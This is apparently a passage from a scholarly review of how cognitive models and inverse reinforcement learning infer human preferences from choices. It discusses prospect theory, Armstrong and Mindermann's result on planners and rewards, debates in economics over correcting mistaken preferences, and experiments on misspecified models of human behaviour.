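If a search finds a real feature of human choice, it should usually find it again. Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo five times from each starting point, and its scores varied fairly little between runs. But they depended on the theory the search started from:

| Task | Standard theory | Search starting from that theory | Search starting from an almost empty model |
|---|---|---|---|
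| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

These are average BICs for new participants. Starting from an established theory helped a lot in the planning task but led to worse theories in the other two tasks.

Searches with similar scores can find different theories. In planning tasks, DisCo's searches that started from a standard theory kept its division between habit and planning, along with a parameter for how much each person plans. GeCCo's best theory for a similar task had no such division and instead used different learning rates for common and rare events. The participants were different, so we can't tell whether the searches or the people caused the difference.

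The planning parameter, at least, seems to reflect differences between people. In the runs that Kwon and colleagues show, it was higher for participants with higher IQs and lower for older ones, as earlier research had found, though the correlations were small (0.12 to 0.23 in absolute value). The parameter for how consistently people choose correlated positively with IQ in the runs with the check for cheating, but negatively in one run without it.

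Some findings also agree across experiments. In GeCCo's best theory of learning, people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. DisCo found forgetting too, using a different language model and data from different people doing a different learning task. In the standard theory for DisCo's task, people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes, but DisCo's theory has only one learning rate and explains differences between people by how quickly they forget.

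### Recovering a known strategy

Researchers can test whether the forgetting in a discovered theory is real by simulating people who follow a known rule and checking whether the search recovers that rule. Rmus and colleagues did this for decision-making and learning with the search method GeCCo. It recovered the main features of two heuristics and correctly identified a model with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. But when the simulated people tended to repeat their last choice, GeCCo returned a forgetting theory, in which unchosen options lose value.

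Rmus and colleagues consider the two rules similar, and over a single trial they can have the same effect. Suppose a person values options A and B at 0.5 each and has just chosen A. A repetition bonus of 0.1 puts A ahead by 0.1. If the person instead forgets a fifth of B's value, B falls to 0.4, which also puts A ahead by 0.1. The forgetting that both systems found in real people could therefore partly be a habit of repeating choices.

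Longer sequences can separate the explanations. If the person chooses A five times in a row and its value stays at 0.5, the repetition bonus is still 0.1, but forgetting has reduced B's value to about 0.16, which puts A ahead by 0.34. Kwon and colleagues similarly predict from their theory that when the best option changes, people will take longer to switch to it the longer they have left it unchosen.

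Even if the search finds the right rule, different parameter values may produce nearly the same choices. The direct test is to simulate choices from known values and check whether fitting the model recovers those values. DisCo checks less directly, by finding parameters whose estimates are strongly correlated across people or hardly vary between them, and prompting the language model to remove or merge them. This eliminates obvious duplicates, but it doesn't show how accurately the remaining parameters can be estimated for one person.

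AutoCog, a system described in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), is the most complete attempt to test discovered theories on new data. It uses language models to argue for competing theories, design experiments to distinguish them, run the experiments on people and write a new theory from the results. The system was also tested in simulations that included deliberately odd strategies, which are harder to find by repeating the literature. In these simulations, it produced theories that predicted held-out behaviour better than either of the theories it started with.

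With real participants, AutoCog found that people become less sensitive to further increases in the value of a cue, such as an expert's rating. This resembles prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity to money, but according to the paper, nobody had reported it for cues. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed the prediction. This is better evidence than a low BIC, because the researchers committed to the prediction before seeing the data.

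## Why predicting choices does not settle what people value

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between 3 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4, and takes the gamble 36% of the time. At least two models predict this rate exactly. One is cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, in which the person turns down the gamble mainly because they underweight the 0.8 chance. The other is expected utility with a square-root utility function and a determinism parameter $\beta$ of about 4.33. In this model, the person does not distort the probability, but each extra unit of money adds much less utility than the one before.

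| Model | Sure 3 | Gamble | Difference times $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, $\beta=1$ | 2.63 | 2.06 | −0.57 | 36% |
| Square-root utility, $\beta=4.33$ | 1.73 | 1.60 | −0.57 | 36% |

Suppose an assistant has to choose for this person, and its designers regard probability weighting as an error. The assistant keeps the person's utilities but replaces the weighted probability with the true one. Under prospect theory, the gamble is then worth $0.8\times 3.39\approx 2.71$ and the sure amount 2.63, so the assistant takes the gamble. The square-root model has no weighting to correct, so the gamble is still worth 1.60 and the sure amount 1.73, and the assistant takes the sure 3. Both models get the same prediction score on this problem whichever option the person chooses, but they lead the assistant to opposite choices.

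### What more choices can settle

Other choices can separate these two models. The table gives the predicted chance of choosing the first option in each pair.

| Choice | Prospect theory | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 36% |
| 20% chance of 4, or a 25% chance of 3 | 53% | 46% |
| 5% chance of 20, or a sure 1 | 70% | 3% |

The models predict different majorities in the second problem, but the predicted rates are so close that it would take about 235 choices to separate them by two standard errors. In the third problem, a few choices would usually be enough.

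Suppose the person takes the 5% chance of 20 about 70% of the time, and prospect theory also wins on every other pair anyone tries. The assistant still doesn't know whether the weighting is an error. The person may want what expected utility would recommend and be bad at handling probabilities. Or the person may really care about certainty and long shots, in which case the sure 3 is better for them, at 2.63 against 2.06. Both hypotheses use the same formula for the person's choices, so they give every possible set of choices $c$ the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where they started:

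$$\frac{P(\text{error}\mid c)}{P(\text{preference}\mid c)}=\frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{preference})}$$

A million more choices between gambles would not change this ratio.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation, is then

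$$\pi=p(R)$$

The assumptions favour the learner. It knows the environment perfectly and knows the whole policy, so it can already predict every action, and further observation would add nothing. It only has to work out which planner and reward produced the behaviour.

Predicting people's choices does not settle what they value, because every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$. For any reward function, the person's planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Whatever a learner does based on its conclusions about the reward, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

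Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. For example, adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the learner sees.

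### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores its reward is an absurd account of a person, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Scientists do this all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. They then show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

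| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything the person does is exactly what they want |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything the person does is what they want least |

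Any pair that fits must generate the person's policy, so a few extra instructions turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy. A few more turn that into a program for any of the absurd pairs. If the simplest pair that fits takes a million bits to write down and the extra instructions together take a thousand, none of the absurd pairs takes more than 1,001,000 bits.

A sensible account of the person is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the account has to include details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they state this only as a conjecture. Their proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that represents the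 sensible account with a single character, so the result covers only languages that can express the extra instructions briefly.

Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour, there is a pair of about the same complexity that fits equally well, with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry, because its predictions depend on the product $\beta V$, which stays the same when both $\beta$ and $V$ change sign. The reversed model describes a person who hates money and usually picks the option they like less. Preference-learning methods rule this out by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value.

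Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The theorem doesn't rule out learning preferences, but it does require the designer to supply some of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that $\beta$ is positive, but reasonable people disagree about probability weighting.

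### Predicting well and modelling mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy world.

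He also explains why better prediction doesn't solve this. A perfect model of the person in the 3-or-4 problem takes the gamble 36% of the time, just as the person does. An assistant meant to do better than the person needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which choices to discard. Held-out tests can't show which model of mistakes is right, because two models that make the same predictions but classify different choices as mistakes get the same squared error, likelihood and completeness.

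Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He thinks learning from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that what a person really wants might not be a well-defined question in cognitive science. Economists have argued about much the same thing, because they have long used people's choices to judge what is good for those people.

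### Correcting answers with prospect theory

One proposal in economics closely resembles the opening example. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, treat expected utility as the right standard for making decisions and prospect theory as a description of how people answer questions about them. Their method has two steps:

1. Use prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from a person's answers.
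2. Put the corrected utilities into the expected-utility formula, and recommend the option with the highest result.

Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once said in a survey that living with a certain illness would be exactly as good as an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, ordinary expected utility gives the illness a value of 0.80. Prospect theory's weighting function lowers this to about 0.61, leaving loss aversion aside. (The weighting parameter is again 0.61, which Bleichrodt and colleagues also use in their supplementary tables.) If the operation now available has a 70% chance of success, this correction reverses the decision implied by the patient's own answer, from not operating to operating.

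Bleichrodt and colleagues have some evidence for the method. Researchers can measure utilities by asking which sure outcome is as good as a given gamble, or which probability makes a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. Under expected utility, the two procedures should produce the same utilities, but in practice they don't. In an experiment, correcting the answers using prospect theory removed the discrepancies. This is good evidence that prospect theory describes the answers, but it doesn't show that the probability weighting is a mistake. The corrected utilities would agree just as well if the patient cared about certainty for its own sake.

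Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, look for mistakes in people's choices. In one of their examples, a person has watched a fair coin land heads six times. A correct bet on tails now pays a dollar with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads pays a dollar with probability 0.55. If the person bets on tails, they are either wrong about the coin or enjoy money more when it comes with tails. Köszegi and Rabin find the second explanation silly. If they assume that the person's liking for money doesn't depend on the coin, the bet reveals a false belief, which they can correct for when they infer the person's other preferences.

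One reply to critics of untestable assumptions about what people value is that even the standard theory of rational choice needs them. A perfectly rational person might prefer cake to a painful death whenever they have a choice, yet be happier with death if someone imposed it on them. No choice could rule this out, because choices only show what the person prefers when they have a choice.

But their test probably wouldn't classify probability weighting as a false belief. If a person applies the weights to the overall chance of winning, a higher chance always gets a higher weight, so they pick whichever bet is more likely to pay. They would pass the test and still turn down the 0.8 chance of 4.

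Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a similar objection against Bleichrodt and colleagues. Someone who weights probabilities behaves as if they had the odds wrong, even though the experimenter has just told them the odds and they could state them correctly if asked. Nor do people seem to try to calculate expected utilities and make mistakes, so it is unclear where the error is supposed to occur.

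### Counting only some of the choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid the question of what people really want by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the options, the time of the decision, or which option is the default. These conditions can affect a choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Roughly, one option is better for a person than a second if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

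In a well-known experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who already owned a coffee mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, the criterion would rank $10 above the mug and the mug above $2. At $5, the person would keep a mug they already owned but take the money if they owned neither, so the criterion would give no ranking.

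Analysts can shrink the gap by excluding choices they consider unreliable, for instance because the person was confused. But Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts can't tell from the choices themselves which ones to exclude. If someone plans on Monday to resist a temptation and gives in on Tuesday, one analyst may trust the cool-headed plan, while another may think the person properly appreciates the reward only on Tuesday.

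Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives different advice from Bleichrodt and colleagues' method in the 3-or-4 problem. A person who always takes the sure 3, but prefers a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3, violates expected utility. Bernheim and Rangel see no conflict and accept both choices, because the two problems contain different options.

The criterion is hard to apply to large datasets, though, because it relies on there being options that people never choose. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule chooses every option some of the time, so the criterion, read literally, would rank almost no options. An analyst could ignore rare choices, but would then have to decide how rare a choice must be to be ignored, which in effect means adopting a model of error.

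Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly, for instance by asking people how happy they are, instead of inferring it from choices has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. Infante and colleagues add that people's reports of their happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

Most proposals for correcting choices assume that the person has consistent preferences underneath the mistakes. Infante and colleagues describe this as imagining an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They object that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent, and that rational choice needs a psychological explanation just as much as irrational choice does.

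They illustrate the problem with an ordinary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not settle which is better. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is at the front, and removing all of Joe's limitations would reveal no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

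Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to treat paying one supplier more for electricity identical to another's as a mistake. Choosing a dominated gamble is similar. A preference learner can treat both as errors with little controversy, but there is no comparable objective ranking of options to show that probability weighting is an error.

Researchers can also ask people to reflect on their choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and a co-author gave people an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider if their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. This is evidence that some people regard their violations as mistakes, and the lottery choices alone could not have provided it.

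But agreeing to be consistent doesn't determine which choice to change. A person who takes the sure 3 and also the 20% chance of 4 can satisfy expected utility by switching either one. Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility as a standard for rational choice, found a similar conflict in his own preferences. He preferred a certain 500,000 dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of 500,000. After redescribing all the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, he decided that the second preference was the mistake. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think that another line of reflection would have led him to the same conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann describe experiments on the same paradox in which some people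 changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

Infante and colleagues would accept the method of Bleichrodt and colleagues if it were described more modestly. A doctor who has to decide may force a patient's inconsistent answers into a consistent model, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. Bleichrodt and colleagues come close to this view. They concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and they defend their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide using poor data.

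The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports correcting preferences, published a comment on the criticism, and Infante and colleagues replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than that they came from a certain process of reasoning. This answers the psychological objection better than Savage's difficulty, because there may be more than one consistent set of preferences.

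### Reading values off the best predictors

The models that best predict choices between gambles don't make it any easier to learn what people value. The unconstrained network trained on Choices13k has no variable that stands for the value of a gamble. Inverting the Boltzmann rule would turn its predicted probabilities into differences in value, but those differences may be inconsistent. Suppose the network predicts that 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 60% choose C over A. At $\beta=1$, the first gamble in each pair must then be worth about 0.41 more than the second. No set of values fits all three predictions, because A would have to be worth about 1.22 more than itself.

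Even when the rates are consistent, treating them as values means accepting one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, in which people want whatever they do. An assistant that used the network this way would always recommend the more popular option. So would an assistant that used a language model fine-tuned on experiment transcripts, because that model also produces only the probability of each response.

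The mixture of theories has two utility functions and mixes them differently depending on the gambles on offer. An assistant could use the symmetric function, the loss-averse one or some average, and the prediction scores give no reason to prefer any of these. The mixture treats choices separately as errors only when people choose a clearly worse gamble.

The expected value in BEAST's equation is a more obvious candidate for what a person values. If the imagined outcomes only distort the person's choice, they should take the 0.8 chance of 4, which has an expected value of 3.2. But a person who imagines ending up with nothing may be anticipating disappointment they would really feel, and the equation is the same in both cases.

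### What a wrong model does with its errors

Accuracy still matters. When a preference learner's observation model can't explain a person's behaviour, the learner can often fit that behaviour only by adjusting its estimates of the person's values and the amount of noise.

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans give an example of inferring preferences with a wrong model of the person. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. One learning algorithm models her as optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. An optimal agent would do the task immediately or never, so after six days of delay the algorithm assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she finally does the task, the algorithm attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second algorithm, which allows for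 the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

The same thing can happen with gambles. Suppose a person follows prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and a learner assumes expected utility with a power function for money. The person usually turns down the 0.8 chance of 4, which fits the learner's model only if the exponent is below about 0.78. But the person usually prefers a 5% chance of 20 to a sure 1, which requires an exponent above 1. If the learner has seen only choices like the second, it will infer that the person is risk-seeking and choose an even chance of 20 over a sure 10 on their behalf. The sure 10 is better for the person whether or not probability weighting is an error, because its value is 7.59, while the gamble's is 5.87 with the weighting and 6.98 without it.

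So the more accurate model can lead to better advice even when nobody has settled what counts as a mistake. Theoretical work suggests another reason to want accuracy, which is that very small errors in the observation model can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

The model that predicts choices slightly better may not be the one that has the person's values right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but if it makes a few small errors about how the person plans, it will score below 99%, and a researcher who chooses by score will pick the wrong model.

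Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect, but not guaranteed, that a model with the right goal would eventually predict best because it would also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the work. Linguists expected models that represented grammatical structure to predict text best, but for a long time simpler models that relied mostly on the preceding words did better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100, and concentrating on getting those right. But a researcher already needs some idea of what the person might be working towards to identify those predictions.

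## Experiments that test observation models by the values they recover

When researchers know what people want, they can check directly whether an observation model infers the right values from choices. A model that predicts well with the wrong goal, like the one in Steinhardt and Evans's example, fails this kind of test. The experiments follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Fix a true reward, either by programming it into simulated people or by teaching it to real ones.
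2. Collect their choices.
3. Infer the reward from these choices under different observation models.
4. Compare the inferred rewards with the true one, or find the best behaviour for each inferred reward and score it by the true reward.

Most of the people in these experiments are simulated. Chan, Critch and Dragan explain in *Human irrationality* (2021) that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered, and that nobody can observe their rewards. Asking people to report their rewards doesn't solve this, because researchers would have to assume which biases affect the reports.

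In a simulation, researchers know the true reward exactly, but the results only show what would happen if people had the biases the researchers programmed. A simulated person also has a definite reward function by construction, but Infante and colleagues doubt that real people have anything like it.

### The cost of assuming the Boltzmann rule

A rational planner values a situation $s$ by the best action available in it, counting both the immediate reward and what comes later:

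$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. Chan and colleagues created biased planners by changing one part of this formula at a time. Changing $P$ makes a planner too optimistic or too confident of being in control, and lowering $\gamma$ makes it short-sighted. They also tried a version of loss aversion, which changes $r$, and Boltzmann noise, which replaces the maximum.

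The experiments tested the planners in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 actions and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the true reward. When the learner wrongly assumed that a biased planner followed the Boltzmann rule, it often scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour.

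A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a nearby prize is worth 1, and the learner starts with a 50% probability that a distant prize is worth 4 and a 50% probability that it is worth 0. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so they always choose the nearby prize. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ gives this choice a probability of 5% if the distant prize is worth 4 and 73% if it is worth 0. After one observation, its probability that the distant prize is worth 4 falls to 6%. Its log loss is 2.80 if the prize is worth 4 and 0.06 if it is worth 0, for an average of 1.43. Keeping both probabilities at 50% would have given a log loss of 0.69. More observations would increase the learner's confidence without improving its accuracy.

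In many cases the learner did much better than with the Boltzmann rule if it assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. Modelling a bias also helped when the learner confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply.

A learner can also try to learn a person's bias while interacting with them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* describes a model in which a person's deviations from the best behaviour persist from one action to the next, so the learner can adapt to them within a single episode. The model did as well as imitation learning at predicting people and collaborating with them, while using far less data. These results don't show whether the model would also infer rewards more accurately.

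### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

If the learner knows the bias, biased choices can be more informative than rational ones. Suppose the learner knows that one option is better than another, but not whether the difference is 1 or 2. A rational person takes the better option in both cases, so their choices don't show how large the difference is. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ takes it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so a learner that knows $\beta$ can work out the difference after enough choices.

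In the random worlds, the learner inferred the reward better from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour at one or more strengths of every bias except loss aversion. This exception matters for research on gambles because loss aversion was the bias based on prospect theory. But it changed only how the planner valued gains and losses and didn't include probability weighting, so the result is weak evidence about the full theory.

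Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. The simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Performance with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a different inference method, and 1 is the highest possible similarity. Guessing among four rewards scores 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead. These drivers merged between two other cars whatever their reward was. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

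The inferred reward closest to the true one did not lead to the best performance. With so few settings this may be chance, but it means the two ways of scoring a reward can disagree.

### How far a small modelling error can spread

No observation model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one recovers nearly correct values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two results that together suggest it often will, but may not always.

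The first result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, the true model of the person could be almost identical to the assumed one, and the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters could still be more than half of the largest possible.

The proof changes the person's behaviour only around the actions that the learner observed. Suppose the learner sees an action of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and concludes that the person likes high numbers. In fact, the person is a billion times more likely to choose within a tiny window around 0.9 if they like low numbers. If the window is a trillionth wide, they land in it only about once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model of how the person chooses is hard to tell apart from the true one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely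 in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

The second result limits the error. If $\theta^*$ contains the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's true choice probabilities and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

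The divergence $D_{KL}$ is the assumed model's average negative log-likelihood minus the lowest achievable one, so the bound relates the accuracy of the inferred values to an ordinary prediction score. However, that score has to be computed with the true reward in the model. In Choices13k, researchers have to fit the utilities to the choices, which can hide a wrong model's errors.

The bound has two conditions. A single reward must best explain the data under the true model, and the log-probability of every choice must curve downwards in the reward parameters by at least a fixed amount, $c$. Roughly, the second condition means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, though they found many natural biases satisfy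 it.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound may be loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two gambles whose values differ by $\theta$, $c$ can be at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the most lopsided choice rate the model allows. If the rates stay between 25% and 75%, a divergence of 0.001 limits the typical error in $\theta$ to about 0.10. If they can reach 99%, the limit rises to about 0.45.

Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much the divergence can grow when the learner has the wrong discount rate. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.95, the limit is 320. A model that guessed at random between the two actions would have a divergence of at most 0.69, so the limit is useless in this case.

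Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people were either short-sighted or overestimated their control, and small errors in the learner's model of them led to small errors in the reward it inferred.

The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position, which the researchers knew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong position, and its inference improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

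This test was favourable because the "real behaviour" was a single imitation of all ten players, the reward had only one unknown number, and each new model was a direct step towards the right answer. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it brings the model closer to the right answer.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which modelling errors leave the inferred reward good enough, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to produce the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving.

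| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if people take the best action most often in every situation and every other action sometimes | A wrong determinism parameter only |

The guessing that Thomas and colleagues estimated for online workers meets the weaker standard, because the better option is still the more popular one. Probability weighting may not meet it, because if people really value the 0.8 chance of 4 at its expected value, most of them choose the worse option in the 3-or-4 problem, and a Boltzmann learner will draw the wrong conclusion.

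The stronger standard matters when someone can't have the best of everything. Suppose A is better than B by 1 in one decision, and C is better than D by 2 in another. A learner that infers differences of 1.2 and 1.1 still correctly recommends A over B and C over D. But if the person must choose between getting A with D and getting B with C, the learner recommends A with D, which is the worse pair.

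Neither perfect rationality nor the Boltzmann rule tolerated any error in the discount rate or in the probabilities of what happens next. But Skalse and Abate required an exact match, and they expected small errors to lead to similar behaviour. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of behaviours, to 1, for the opposite ranking. They could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate or the probabilities.

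A gamble illustrates the problem with probabilities. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.8. One reward function assigns 4 to winning and 0 to losing, and another assigns 3 to winning and 4 to losing. Both give the gamble an average reward of 3.2, so choices about this gamble can't distinguish them. If the person acts as though the chance were 0.61, the averages become 2.44 and 3.39.

The second function is implausible for money, and most experiments rule it out because they use the same payoff in many gambles. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still one of the rewards allowed.

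They also proved that no model whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward can guarantee an accurate inference when the observed behaviour is slightly off. The Boltzmann rule is one such model. If someone chooses A 50.1% of the time, a small error in that rate can make B look better. This mistake does little harm when the person is nearly indifferent. But a rate close to one half can also come from a strong preference and a very low $\beta$, and then the mistake is serious.

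These results are compatible with the bound by Hong and colleagues, which assumes that one reward explains the data better than any other. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any ranking. Two tiny rewards can also be close together even though they lead to opposite behaviour.

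### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, measured both how well two observation models predicted real people and how good the inferred rewards were. People watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid and said which they preferred. Learning methods usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip, with Boltzmann noise. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, which measures how far the van's actions fall short of the best available:

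$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V(\text{end})\Big]$$

$V$ is the total reward from a position onwards if the van takes the best route. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the van is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

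The researchers recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk and taught them the task, expressing the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination was worth $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step usually cost $1 or $2. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

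To score the predictions, Knox and colleagues put the taught reward into each model and fitted only the reward's scale, so fitting the wrong values couldn't mask a model's errors.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, summed reward and end value, weighted separately | 0.548 |

If we treat the last model as the best achievable, the regret model is 83% complete and the summed-reward model is 50% complete. The fitted weights show that people gave the van's starting position about half the weight it has in the regret model.

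The researchers then hid the taught reward, inferred a reward from the preferences under each model, and worked out the best way to drive for each inferred reward. They scored this driving by the taught reward, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible. With all the data, both models scored above 0.9. When the researchers divided the data into sets of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model reached 0.9 more often.

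### Did better prediction produce the better reward?

Of the two main models, the one that predicted choices better also recovered the better reward, but its better predictions were probably not the only reason. When two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally. The summed-reward model therefore makes the same predictions whether the reward for each step is −1 or +1. If it is +1, the van can collect more reward by driving indefinitely than by arriving.

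This happened in the experiment when only the first 1,437 preferences were used. The summed-reward model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues collected the remaining preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, and some of the new clips ended early, which removes the ambiguity.

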